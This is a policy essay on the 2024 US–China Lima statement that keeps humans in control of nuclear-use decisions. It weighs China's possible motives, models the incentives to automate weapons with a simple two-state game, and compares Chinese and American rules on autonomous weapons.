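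Chris McGuire, a former colleague of Sullivan's who led policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council, doubts that such proposals would succeed. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he calls the 2024 agreement sensible and important but says nuclear use is "likely a class of one". He sees no other military capability where both countries would willingly forgo the advantages of integrating AI, and he expects China to resist any agreement that constrains its AI development.

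But the Lima statement left both countries free to use AI in the rest of their nuclear systems, where Sun considers a complete ban unrealistic. A similar agreement on conventional weapons could let software find and track a target while a person gave permission to fire. Requiring that permission would be only a small disadvantage when officers have time to plan a strike, so McGuire's prediction is most convincing for missile defence and other uses that need split-second decisions.

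Verification is the other obstacle. It is difficult to tell from outside what software a drone runs, and Kahl, writing in Sisson's collection, raises two more problems. The same software may run on civilian and military networks, and thorough inspections might expose military secrets or create openings for espionage. Kahl therefore recommends "no-regrets" measures, such as notifying the other side of exercises with drone swarms and exchanging documents on how each military tests its AI systems.

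If the Lima statement can be extended to weapons that matter in battle, that will undermine the prediction that China will refuse limits on them, which the statement alone cannot do. The statement provides a principle and a precedent for extending it, but does not show that China would accept the next step.

### Agreement between competitors

In Lima, Sullivan said the statement reflected how the two countries could manage risk "even with competition". The two presidents affirmed human control of nuclear decisions in the same 90-minute meeting in which they disagreed over American export controls on advanced technology. Xi criticised the controls in his opening remarks, as NHPR reported, and Biden defended them. Sullivan said that Biden's team would urge the next administration to keep them.

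This counts against an assumption behind Hegseth's memorandum and NSPM-11, that a country seeking a decisive lead has no use for agreed limits. It is not direct evidence about whether autonomy is an advantage or whether China would cheat. Kahl supports the point by noting that during the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and limited their own arsenals while remaining rivals.

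McGuire draws a different lesson from that history. He argues that American and Soviet negotiators achieved nothing substantive on nuclear weapons until the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, and that within nine months of it the two countries had signed agreements on a hotline and a limited test ban. Chinese leaders have had no comparable scare. He also points to the Geneva talks on AI in May 2024, where the United States sent technical experts and China sent diplomats who complained about export controls. MacCarthy and Schonander also describe a mismatch between the delegations. Sullivan concedes that the talks produced no significant results but says they identified areas of risk for further work. Competition evidently disrupts technical talks more easily than it disrupts agreement on a one-sentence principle.

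McGuire accepts that rivals may be able to agree, but he first wants the United States to tighten export controls until its AI lead grows from an estimated eight months to eighteen or twenty-four. In his view, Beijing would then have a reason to negotiate limits and, fearing detection and reprisal, to keep them. Sullivan also wants to preserve the American lead, but he wants senior officials to start talking now. They disagree largely about when to negotiate, so someone who accepts the race argument today could side with McGuire without ruling out a limit later.

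Experienced negotiators seem to share some of his pessimism. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, asked two groups to rate twelve topics for an official dialogue on AI safety. Seven former officials who had taken part in government talks with China gave only two topics a better than 50 per cent chance of productive dialogue: nuclear risk, and the use of new AI models to fix flaws in open-source software. Six people involved in Track 2 talks or AI safety work were more optimistic about nearly every topic. Kimmel found the participants through his own contacts and referrals, so the results are only suggestive. But they fit McGuire's view that nuclear weapons are unusual better than the hope that one agreement will lead to many.

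Even an established channel can fail when relations worsen. China suspended several military, law-enforcement and climate dialogues after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022. Kimmel recalls that during the 2023 dispute over a Chinese spy balloon, the American defence secretary tried to reach his counterpart on a line meant for crises, but the Chinese military did not connect the call.

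### Human control as self-interest

A state may want human control for its own reasons, whatever its rival does. Accepting a rule is not a concession if the rule protects the country that follows it. MacCarthy and Schonander's point that both countries would have kept people in charge anyway supports this argument, even though it weakens the Lima statement as a counterexample.

Reliability is one such reason. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, warns that an error in one AI model could spread through connected systems, and that several models working together could behave in ways nobody programmed. He recommends that nuclear-armed states study the conventional sensors, weapons and networks that feed into nuclear decisions as well as the nuclear systems. They could begin without asking a rival to do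 the same.

Leaders also want to protect their own authority. According to Jiang, the Lima principle aims to stop other people or machines from making unauthorised decisions, which secures the national leadership's "absolute control" of nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that authoritarian leaders are even less inclined than elected ones to delegate such decisions, and cites China's "Chairman Responsibility System" as an example of a command structure that codifies this reluctance. On this account, Xi gave up nothing by endorsing a rule against machine launch, because the rule reinforces his authority.

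The third reason is unintended escalation. Kimball warns that autonomous weapons could attack infrastructure connected to an enemy's nuclear forces and provoke nuclear retaliation. A commander trying to keep a war limited would therefore want a person to approve targets near such sites, even if the enemy had no similar rule.

These reasons give grounds to doubt two premises that the claims about Lima do not dispute, that autonomy is an advantage and that a limit only one side keeps must harm that side. In the earlier numerical example, a 90 per cent chance that China would refuse or cheat made the expected loss 9, which outweighed a safety gain of 5. If the weapons prove half as useful as expected, because they misidentify targets or start fights their commanders did not want, the expected loss falls to 4.5. The limit is then worth keeping even though China will probably not keep it.

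A sceptic can answer that this argument is stronger for some weapons than for others. A laser that shoots down drones over a base doesn't threaten a president's authority. The reliability argument will also weaken if AI systems become more dependable than tired soldiers. And a government that keeps people in control for its own reasons can do so through internal policy, with no obligation to China, and can change that policy when its reasons change.

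A public promise can still add to that policy by reassuring the other side. Shanahan notes that it could be destabilising if a country merely appears to be reducing human oversight of nuclear decisions, because fear of a rival's machines may push a government to act faster itself. Two governments that already intend to keep people in charge therefore have a reason to tell each other so. The promise reassures each side only as far as it trusts the other's word, which is why Jiang concedes that even his full list of measures falls far short of credible and verifiable assurances.

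## Whether the statement shows Chinese concern about losing control of AI

China's reason for agreeing to the Lima statement affects what else it might accept. If Beijing fears AI escaping control, it has reason to want limits on other weapons too, but if it only wanted to stop anyone else from launching its missiles, it may see no need to go further. Any plausible motive would have led Beijing to accept such a mild sentence, so the statement alone is not enough to identify which one it had. Other evidence shows that Chinese specialists are uneasy about unreliable military AI. But the leadership's wish to protect its authority, which it could do while giving up almost nothing, explains the agreement better.

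### Four explanations

One explanation for China's agreement to the statement is that its leaders worry about losing control of AI. If so, a nuclear launch is the decision they would be least willing to hand to a machine.

Another possible explanation for China's agreement is that the Communist Party insists on commanding the armed forces. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) answers to the Party, which would object to a machine that could launch a missile for the same reason it would object to a general who launched one without orders. Jiang, the Fudan University scholar, reads the Lima principle this way.

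China may also have given up little by making the promise. Since 1964 it has pledged never to be the first to use nuclear weapons in any conflict, a policy known as no first use. A government that plans to fire only after being attacked has less need of a machine that can respond in minutes. China's command is also already centralised. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, a white paper published by the State Council Information Office in November 2025, describes units as strictly following the orders of the Central Military Commission, through which Xi commands the armed forces.

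Finally, Beijing may have wanted diplomatic credit. Xi was probably meeting Biden for the last time, and a sentence about AI let both men announce a success while the arms-control consultations remained suspended.

More than one of these can be true. They differ in what they predict about China's behaviour elsewhere.

| Explanation | A broader nuclear text | AI that advises commanders | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
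| Fear of losing control of AI | China should welcome it | The PLA should hold back until it trusts the software | No reason to choose November 2024 |
| Party command | China could go either way | The PLA should welcome software that strengthens the top leaders | No reason to choose November 2024 |
| Low cost | China should refuse if the text restricts warning systems or the transmission of orders | The PLA should carry on as before | Any time before the promise becomes expensive |
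| Diplomatic credit | China should prefer a text for which Xi gets credit | No prediction | A summit, with publicity |

### From Seoul to Lima

Two months before the Lima statement, China declined to endorse a document that supported human control of nuclear weapons in broader terms. Governments meeting in Seoul on 9 and 10 September 2024 for a summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) adopted the document, a non-binding Blueprint for Action. Sixty-one countries endorsed it and 30 others at the summit, including China, did not, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit*.

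In the fifth of the blueprint's twenty paragraphs, governments stressed the need for "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on the use of nuclear weapons (REAIM, 2024). France, the United Kingdom and the United States had used almost the same words in their 2022 working paper. To endorse the blueprint, China would have had to adopt wording that three other nuclear powers had written.

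China gave no reason for declining. Asked about the summit the next day, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning listed China's principles for governing AI and said other countries had received them well (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on September 11, 2024*, 2024). Fox News pointed out that Mao never explained the decision. The state-run Global Times complained in *Chinese delegation elaborates on China’s principles of AI governance at summit* (2024) that foreign media had "hyped" the refusal. It also reported that Ma Shengkun, the head of the Chinese delegation, had urged major powers to respect other countries' security concerns and prevent an arms race.

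Beijing probably did not object to the principle of human control of weapons, because its own position since 2021 has been worded more strongly than the blueprint, which asks for "appropriate human involvement". It may have disliked the forum. In the 2025 white paper, China rejects rules drawn up by "certain country blocs" and says the United Nations should play the central role. But DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* reported that China had endorsed a modest "call to action" at the first REAIM summit, in The Hague in 2023. In Seoul, governments added details, including a paragraph on weapons of mass destruction that contains the nuclear clause, so that clause may have been one of the obstacles.

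China's refusal to sign the declaration at the next REAIM summit, in Spain in 2026, is another clue. The head of its delegation, Li Chijiang, had said there that relevant weapons should always remain under human control. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* summarizes an explanation by Beijing Daily reporter Jin Liang, who said China thought the principles were vague and might entrench Western dominance, and wanted to keep room to develop and deploy its own military AI. This is weak evidence about Seoul, because Jin was a journalist writing about a later text. Still, a government mainly worried about losing control of AI would be less likely to refuse to sign so that it could stay free to deploy it.

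Unlike the Seoul clause, the Lima sentence left out "informing and executing" and did not come with nineteen other paragraphs. Xi also affirmed it alongside the American president, as an equal, instead of joining a text that other governments had drafted.

China probably did not change its mind in those two months. Sullivan recalls a year-long negotiation, so Chinese officials must already have been discussing the sentence when their colleagues turned down the blueprint in Seoul. He also describes the Chinese as "inherently sceptical" of American proposals for reducing risk. After an earlier attempt failed in November 2023, Lawfare suggested a psychological reason, reactive devaluation. People tend to value an offer less when it comes from an adversary, and the Americans were offering a promise they had already made on their own.

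Like China, the United States hesitated over the broader wording. It put a similar clause in a draft declaration on military AI in February 2023 but removed it by November. An American official told the United Nations that this was to keep the clause from becoming a "stumbling block". In spring 2024 another American official publicly asked both China and Russia to declare that only humans would control nuclear weapons, according to Lincoln Daily News' *US official urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI, control*. China agreed only when the text was short and narrow.

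This sequence counts against fear of AI as China's main motive. A faulty warning system could mislead a leader who still makes the final decision, so a government worried about AI in its nuclear forces should have preferred the Seoul clause to the Lima sentence. China's choice fits the explanation that it accepted the Lima sentence because doing so required little of it. But the evidence is only suggestive, because in Seoul China was judging the whole blueprint, not just the nuclear clause.

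### The timing of the agreement

A desire for diplomatic credit explains the statement's timing better than the other motives do. Chinese policy on nuclear command did not visibly change in the autumn of 2024, but Biden was about to leave office and the two presidents needed something to announce at their summit. China also included the nuclear sentence in its main readout, where a government would put something it wanted people to notice.

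China had made a similar gesture before. According to the white paper, China and the United States declared in June 1998 that they would not target their nuclear weapons at each other. Neither country could verify where the other's missiles were aimed. Such declarations reassure the public and improve relations between governments without changing the weapons.

But Biden had only nine weeks left to return any favour. If Beijing wanted credit, it may have been seeking it from other countries, or hoping to have an understanding on record before Trump took office. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) suggests instead that Vladimir Putin's talk of nuclear war had shaken China and made it more willing to hold serious discussions with the West. That would also help explain why Beijing accepted some distance from Russia, but it would mean that China feared reckless leaders rather than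 losing control of AI.

China did little afterwards to claim credit for the statement. The 2025 white paper mentions the 1998 declaration and the five nuclear-weapon states' joint declaration of 2022, but its sections on nuclear arms control and military AI do not mention the Lima statement. *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), by scholars at Fudan University, calls the statement a milestone in the dialogue on AI, but adds that the second round of that dialogue never reached the agenda after Trump's inauguration. China may still have agreed to the statement to gain credit, because a gesture towards Biden would lose much of its use once he had left office. The omission is harder to reconcile with the idea that the statement expressed a deep and continuing fear of losing control of AI.

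### Human control in China's policy documents

China wrote about human control of military AI three years before the Lima statement. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People’s Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) said that relevant weapon systems "must be under human control" and that countries should try to ensure "human suspension at any time", which would let people stop a system that was going wrong. It also warned against the "premature use" of technologies that might have serious consequences.

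These passages are the closest that China's military policy documents come to expressing concern about losing control of AI. A requirement that people can always stop a weapon makes sense only if the weapon might do something they do not want. But the ministry listed this requirement under technological security, next to reliability and data protection, and did not say which weapons were "relevant". China's narrow definition of the autonomous weapons it would ban suggests that the requirement could exclude many weapons.

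China's 2021 paper also urged countries to develop and apply military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner", almost exactly the words the White House used in its Lima readout. The nuclear sentence resembles the pledge that the three Western allies made in 2022. Perhaps each government proposed wording it already favored, in which case China contributed the general call for prudence and agreed to human control of nuclear decisions at American urging.

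Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 repeated the call for prudence. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' submission to the United Nations, *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), the initiative asks all countries, "especially major countries", to be prudent and responsible in developing and using military AI. China also repeated in the submission that relevant weapons must be under human control and that humans must always be "the final subject of responsibility". Responsibility here concerns who answers for a mistake, and a state could hold an officer responsible for a weapon that the officer had no practical way of stopping.

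China has been more explicit about loss of control in civilian policy. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which Chinese technical bodies published in September 2025, treats loss of human control over advanced AI as a danger to guard against. It gives general guidance on AI and sets no rules for the armed forces. Xi also spoke of human control in 2026. A government can take the general danger seriously and still trust its military to manage AI in weapons, so the framework shows that the idea is familiar in Beijing, but not that the idea shaped the Lima statement.

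China's November 2025 white paper covers both nuclear command and military AI. It was the country's third on arms control and, according to the Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation, the first with a full chapter on emerging fields such as AI. The government wrote that people must keep all relevant weapons under control "to prevent unauthorized actions". It used the same word when discussing nuclear forces, saying that its safeguards prevented any "unauthorized or accidental launch".

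The word "unauthorized" can describe a machine that acts on its own, so it is compatible with fear of losing control of AI. But it fits the Party's concern with command more closely, because it treats the lack of permission as the problem, whether a person or a machine acts. Elsewhere in the paper, the government complains of the "uncontrolled use of technologies" alongside data theft and technological crime, so its main worry there is people misusing technology.

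### What Chinese military specialists write

Beijing writes documents like these partly for foreigners, and critics may dismiss them as "cheap talk", as Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) put it in a study of Chinese military writing. CSET has instead examined articles that Chinese officers, engineers and academics write mainly for one another. Sam Bresnick, a CSET researcher, told Lawfare that people in Washington kept assuring him China cared less about AI risks than the United States did. Their reasons never satisfied him, so he decided to read what Chinese experts were saying.

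In *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Bresnick (2024) reviewed 130 Chinese-language journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and focused on the 59 that discussed obstacles to adopting AI and related technologies. People affiliated with the PLA wrote 20 of these, and people in the defence industry wrote 16. Many of the writers doubted that AI was explainable, predictable or controllable enough for war. They feared that it could start or escalate a conflict, or attack civilians and friendly troops. Most of those who discussed AI's shortcomings questioned whether militaries could yet use it responsibly and effectively.

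This is good evidence that people inside China's defence establishment are concerned about AI in weapons, and that they do not voice this concern only to foreign audiences. Only part of the concern is about loss of control as AI researchers use the term. A drone that fires on its own side has failed even if its software mistook a truck for a tank and was not pursuing an aim of its own. The writers also worried that soldiers would refuse to use systems they did not trust, which would waste the investment.

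They mostly wanted technical remedies, such as common standards, better test data, simulations and dedicated testing sites, although some conceded that nobody could test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might face. An engineer who thinks this way might support human control for now but stop supporting it once the tests improved.

Bresnick's sample cannot show how widespread the worry is. He focused on 59 of the 130 articles (45 per cent) because they discussed obstacles, many of which were mundane, such as poor sensors and slow data links. Censorship, on the other hand, may make the worry look less common than it is, because an officer who criticises the PLA's equipment takes a professional risk. Bresnick also does not claim that these authors influence policy.

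Many of the same specialists are enthusiastic about AI, which they expect to speed up decisions, improve targeting and gradually remove people from the battlefield. Bresnick quotes Liu Guozhi, a lieutenant general formerly at the Central Military Commission, who called the shift to AI-enabled warfare a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors. Josh Baughman, an American analyst of the Chinese military, reconciles the two attitudes in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How China's PLA Could Use Tech Like ChatGPT*. He thinks the PLA wants to be the first to use generative AI widely in battle, but will wait until it can fully trust the technology.

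Chinese writers are similarly divided over AI in nuclear command and control. In a survey for the Jamestown Foundation, Richter found that some thought AI could screen large amounts of data from warning sensors and tell false alarms from real ones, giving leaders more time. Some also wanted it to suggest responses. Others warned that a model would have too little good nuclear data to learn from, or that an enemy could deceive it by planting false information. The researcher Zhang Gaosheng argued in April 2025 that putting AI into nuclear command systems would raise the risk of escalation.

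Many other Chinese worries are about American AI. Analysts fear that it will help the United States find China's missiles and submarines, or that drone swarms will attack China's launch sites and command systems before China can retaliate. These writers are afraid that AI will work well for an adversary. The Lima statement does not restrict the use of AI to hunt for nuclear forces, and some of them recommend more mobile missiles in response.

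### Software that strengthens central command

The Party's attitude to its own officers helps to distinguish fear of AI from fear of losing command. Leaders who mainly feared AI would be wary of using it to make up for unreliable officers, while those who mainly feared losing command might welcome that use, provided they controlled the AI.

There are signs of the second attitude. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) reports that the PLA sees AI decision support as a way to compensate for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps. Nouwens's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* discusses AI-enabled command as a way to overcome potential disloyalty. Nouwens warns that it could also make escalation more likely, because outsiders would not understand how the PLA reached its decisions or which data it had used.

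The Party's control of the military can also slow its adoption of AI. Commanders share authority with political commissars, officers who represent the Party, and the analyst Larry Wortzel told The Washington Times (2025) that this arrangement may hinder fast decisions with AI. Bresnick likewise thinks centralised decision-making may limit what the PLA can do with decision support. An outsider who saw Chinese commanders keeping a person in charge of decisions could therefore mistake a political habit for caution about technology.

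Both patterns are consistent with a leadership that wants subordinates to report and obey while it keeps the power to decide. Such a leadership would readily affirm that a human should decide on nuclear use, since that human is Xi. It would have less reason to require human approval lower down, where software might carry out his orders more faithfully than an officer would.

### What the PLA is buying

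The unease expressed in journals has not stopped the PLA from seeking AI for military use. Probasco and her colleagues examined more than 9,000 public requests for AI-related goods and services that the PLA issued in 2023 and 2024, a period that includes the Seoul refusal and the Lima meeting. Among other things, the PLA wanted software to predict the course of political events from news and other sources, a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles, and tools to help choose targets.

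This is hard to reconcile with a general fear of military AI, though China could still fear particular uses of it. Most of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests experiments, and the researchers found none for a major weapons system. An army can test software because it does not yet trust it. The requests were also unclassified, so they reveal little about how China runs its nuclear forces. SIPRI (2026) notes that China, too, has not officially made clear how AI fits into its nuclear posture, so outsiders have to rely on technical, media and industry reports.

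Still, the PLA is seeking AI decision support. The Lima statement does not restrict this, but the Seoul clause would have covered any such support that informed a nuclear decision.

### No first use and a faster alert posture

The explanation that China gave up little by agreeing to the statement depends on its leaders having time to decide. Under the traditional reading of no first use, Chinese forces would absorb a nuclear strike and retaliate afterwards, perhaps much later, so leaders could wait for proof that an attack had happened.

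China may be moving away from this posture. The Jamestown Foundation survey cites a December 2024 Pentagon assessment that China is building satellites and ground-based sensors to give itself the option of launching on warning, or firing back after detecting incoming missiles but before they explode. China's own white paper says it is improving "strategic early warning" and "rapid response". The European Leadership Network's *Cloudbusting* (2024) says the nuclear build-up is raising questions about whether no first use still fits China's posture. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Should We Read China’s First White Paper on Arms Control* describes Beijing as struggling to reconcile its growing arsenal with its image of responsible restraint.

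Beijing can argue that launching on warning is consistent with its no-first-use policy because the enemy has already fired. But if its sensors gave a false warning, China would start a nuclear war while believing that it was retaliating.

Launching on warning also cuts the time for a decision to minutes, which makes AI more useful for sorting the data and makes it harder to insist on a human decision. Another danger, according to analysts at China's National University of Defense Technology, is that an AI-enabled cyberattack could disable nuclear systems so quickly that a government prepared to launch on warning would feel pressure to fire before it knew who was responsible.

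Chinese leaders worried about losing control of AI would have reason to avoid such a posture, or at least to keep AI out of the warning systems it depends on. If they mainly wanted to protect their missiles and their own authority, they could build the sensors, let software interpret the data and leave the final order to Xi. The second course is closer to what outsiders can see, although the Pentagon was describing an option still being built, not a standing practice.

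The Lima promise will become a better test of Chinese motives as these forces develop. China gave up little by affirming human control when its plans allowed hours or days for a decision. If it still insists on a human decision once its forces can launch within minutes, or accepts limits on the software used to warn Xi that an attack is under way, it will be giving up speed that its military might want.

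## Why the agreement stopped at nuclear use

Automating a nuclear launch offers a state less than automating a drone, and at far greater risk. The weak version of the race argument and McGuire's doubts about a wider agreement both depend on this difference in incentives. A simple game model shows what this explanation implies. The two countries' rules, budgets and military problems offer evidence that doesn't depend on whether they reached an agreement.

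The Lima texts fit the explanation only loosely. Outsiders cannot tell whether anyone proposed a firmer rule on other weapons and was refused, or the negotiators started with the easiest subject.

### A two-state game

In a simple model, two rival states each decide whether to keep human control of a type of weapon or automate it. Automating gives a state an advantage worth *b* and causes its rival an equal loss. It also creates a risk of accidents, such as an attack that nobody ordered, with an expected harm of *c* to each state. The numbers below are illustrative because nobody has measured these quantities.

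| What the states do | General payoff | Nuclear use (*b* = 1, *c* = 10) | Fast conventional weapon (*b* = 5, *c* = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep human control | 0 each | 0 each | 0 each |
| One automates alone | *b* − *c* for that state, −*b* − *c* for its rival | −9 and −11 | 3 and −7 |
| Both automate | −2*c* each | −20 each | −4 each |

When both automate, their advantages cancel out and each state bears the cost of two sets of accidents, which is why each gets −2*c*.

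If the rival keeps human control, a state that automates moves from 0 to *b* − *c*. If the rival automates, the state gets −*b* − *c* by keeping control and −2*c* by automating too, so automating again changes its payoff by *b* − *c*. Whatever its rival does, a state therefore does better to keep human control if *c* is greater than *b*, and to automate if *b* is greater than *c*.

With the nuclear numbers, automating lowers a state's payoff by 9 whether or not the other state automates. Neither state therefore needs trust, inspections or even an agreement to keep humans in control. This matches MacCarthy and Schonander's view that the two governments negotiated an announcement in Lima rather than a change in behaviour. It also explains how they could do without verification, which would have been essential if either could gain by cheating.

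With the conventional numbers, automating earns a state 3 more whatever the other state does. Both therefore automate and end up with −4, although both would have preferred the 0 they would get by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Each state counts its own losses from accidents but ignores the harm it does to the other. A promise alone doesn't help, because each state would still gain by breaking it. The race argument is also right, in this game, that a state does worse by holding back alone. If only one state keeps human control, it gets −7, compared with −4 if it joins the race.

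### Repeated play and detection

Rivals face each other year after year, so a state that cheats today may be punished later. Suppose both states keep a limit until one catches the other cheating, and then both automate permanently. This threat is credible because, when *b* is greater than *c*, each state's best response to a rival that automates is to automate too.

Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a state gives to the next period compared with the present one, and let *k* be the number of periods before its rival sees the cheating. A cheat collects *b* − *c* in each of the first *k* periods and −2*c* in every period after that. Discounted to the present, these add up to:

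(*b* − *c*)(1 − δᵏ)/(1 − δ) − 2*c*δᵏ/(1 − δ)

A state that keeps the limit gets 0, so cheating doesn't pay if this total is zero or less. Multiplying by 1 − δ turns the condition into (*b* − *c*)(1 − δᵏ) ≤ 2*c*δᵏ, and collecting the terms in δᵏ gives:

δᵏ ≥ (*b* − *c*)/(*b* + *c*)

For the fast conventional weapon, the right-hand side is 3/7, or about 0.43. If the rival detects cheating after one period, a limit holds as long as each state values the next period at least 43 per cent as much as the present one. If detection takes five periods, that figure rises to about 84 per cent, because δ⁵ must be at least 3/7.

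So in this model a limit on conventional weapons can hold, but only if governments are patient and detect cheating reasonably quickly. A government that sees a one-in-five chance each period that war will end the arrangement cannot give the next period a weight above 0.8. For that government, the limit would hold only if cheating were detected within three periods.

The formula also understates the risk to the state that complies. That state loses 7 in every period that the other side cheats undetected, or 35 over five periods before discounting. An American official might be willing to observe a limit but still refuse to sign one, for fear that China is less patient than the United States or better at hiding violations.

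### What the model leaves out

The game assigns a score of zero to keeping human control, as though people made no mistakes. Ray Ramos, a former US Army Ranger, describes one such mistake in *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026). In August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight in Afghanistan, he authorised his platoon to fire after radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team had all pointed to the same conclusion. The platoon hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos still opposes letting machines make such decisions, but he thinks software that compared the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome.

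If machines made fewer mistakes than people, *c* could be negative, and a limit would lead to more deaths. According to the Congressional Research Service, the US government argued similarly in a March 2018 white paper that automated identification and engagement could let weapons strike military targets more accurately, with less risk to civilians.

The game also divides the harm from accidents equally, which is more realistic for nuclear war than for drones. A mistaken nuclear launch would probably bring retaliation on the state that made it. In July 2026, a Russian drone guided by experimental AI killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, according to *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026). Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station, but the drone failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering.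 The accident harmed Ukrainians rather than Russia. A state that expects accidents to harm mostly foreigners has less reason to hold back than the model implies.

Militaries also want automation to protect their own people, not only to gain an advantage over a rival. After Iran shot down an American F-15E in April 2026, the rescue of its two crew members involved 155 aircraft and hundreds of personnel, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. An uncrewed aircraft would have needed no rescue, even if a person had piloted it remotely, so this is a better argument for removing the crew than for removing human approval.

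Real states also differ from each other, choose among many degrees of automation, and have other rivals. A limit that satisfied Washington and Beijing would leave both facing Russia, which has not agreed to it. Above all, governments act on their own estimates of *b* and *c*, and each may overestimate how much the other expects to gain.

### Time to decide

The value of automating a launch decision depends partly on how much time leaders have to decide. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to reach its target, and one fired from a nearby submarine can take much less. A machine could save several minutes, but they matter mainly to a state that must launch before the incoming warheads land. A state with missile submarines hidden at sea can retaliate the next day. The advantage of automation would grow if a state's leaders feared that a first strike would destroy their forces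 or kill them, which is why China's apparent interest in launching on warning matters. In the example, though, the advantage would have to grow more than tenfold before automating made sense.

Conventional defence allows much less time to respond. In Michael's hypothetical hypersonic missile attack, the defenders had 90 seconds, and a crew that misses its chance to shoot down a missile can't do it later. In some fields, people already react too slowly to make a difference. According to a 2020 paper from the Stanley Center, an American foundation, people can rely only on intelligent weapons to fight one another autonomously in cyberspace and the electromagnetic spectrum.

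Autonomy would also help drones that lose the link to their operator, most of which now become "scrap", as CSIS put it. Drones now carry out about 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine. A single small attack drone can occupy three to six people, including a pilot, someone watching the sensors, an engineer and a commander. Autonomy would save labour as well as time, which gives armies that use hundreds of thousands of drones a month a strong reason to want it.

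Much of this advantage is still a forecast. In mid-2026 CSIS judged that nobody had fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning drones that plan their own route, navigate without satellites, find a target and choose how to strike it. Russia had come closest with its V2U drone. Simpler systems can still meet the American definition of an autonomous weapon. Castellanos-Jankiewicz describes an attack about two years earlier in which ten drones, using AI to identify targets in a chosen area near Bakhmut, killed at least two soldiers.

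American spending suggests that the Pentagon believes the forecast. The department set up the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in late 2025 with $225 million. The group's budget request for the 2027 fiscal year was roughly $54 billion, about 240 times as much. In September 2026 Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the staff preparing the command have set a deadline of 1 October 2027 for its first working capability. The command's approved mission includes "winning the cost exchange", or destroying expensive enemy equipment with cheap uncrewed systems.

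Budgets show what officials expect to gain. The game depends on those expectations, even if they turn out to be wrong, because states choose according to the payoffs they believe they face. A command with its own budget, commander and career paths will also have a stake in autonomy, which will make a later limit harder for an American president to accept. However, much of the money may buy drones that are uncrewed but not autonomous, because people still direct them.

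### The weapons China would ban

China's position on autonomous weapons provides a test of the explanation that doesn't depend on the American debate. If the explanation is right, we would expect Beijing to offer to ban dangerous weapons that have little use, and to avoid limits on weapons that would help it in battle.

Governments discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a United Nations treaty. *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation to CCW*, written for the treaty's fifth review conference, noted the humanitarian concerns about these weapons and the lack of an agreed definition. In April 2018 China proposed its own definition. As Lawfare pointed out, the definition was very narrow, and China proposed it only days before its delegation called for a ban.

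Under the 2018 definition, autonomy meant no human intervention or control during the "entire process of executing a task". The weapon also had to be lethal, indiscriminate and impossible to stop once started. China's 2022 working paper used much the same list for the weapons it considered unacceptable, with uncontrolled evolution as the fifth trait. Since the ban covers only weapons with all five traits, a drone that its operator can recall is exempt. The drones that attacked near Bakhmut would also have been exempt unless their software had been evolving beyond its makers' control.

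Few commanders would want a weapon with all five traits, because they could not call it off, predict what it would attack or be sure it would spare their own troops. In the game, *c* is greater than *b*, so China could give up such weapons and lose almost nothing, as it could with automated nuclear launch.

According to the Lieber Institute, China proposes regulating every other autonomous weapon to guarantee "appropriate" human involvement, which leaves the regulating state wide discretion over what counts as appropriate. China's disarmament ambassador, Li Song, called its 2021 position paper the country's first proposal to regulate military uses of AI, Xinhua (2021) reported. In a later working paper, China (2025) said that military AI should comply with international humanitarian law and that states should "strive to minimize collateral casualties". A military could meet that standard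 with weapons that choose their own targets, as long as their choices complied with the law and limited collateral casualties.

China may have meant its narrow definition as an opening offer, but it has kept nearly the same criteria for years, which is easier to explain if it values the weapons they leave out. China did write in its 2022 paper that its classification should not hamper further discussion of definitions, and its proposal was only one of several. UNIDIR's *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023) collects others from 2022, including a Russian paper, a joint paper by seven European countries and elements for a legally binding agreement.

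### The American rule on human judgement

The American standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" comes from Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither this version nor the 2012 original made clear what level is appropriate or who decides.

The US standard of "appropriate" human judgement is deliberately vague. In a 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. Human judgement refers to broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, not to manual control of it, so a commander can exercise it by releasing a drone that will later pick its own target.

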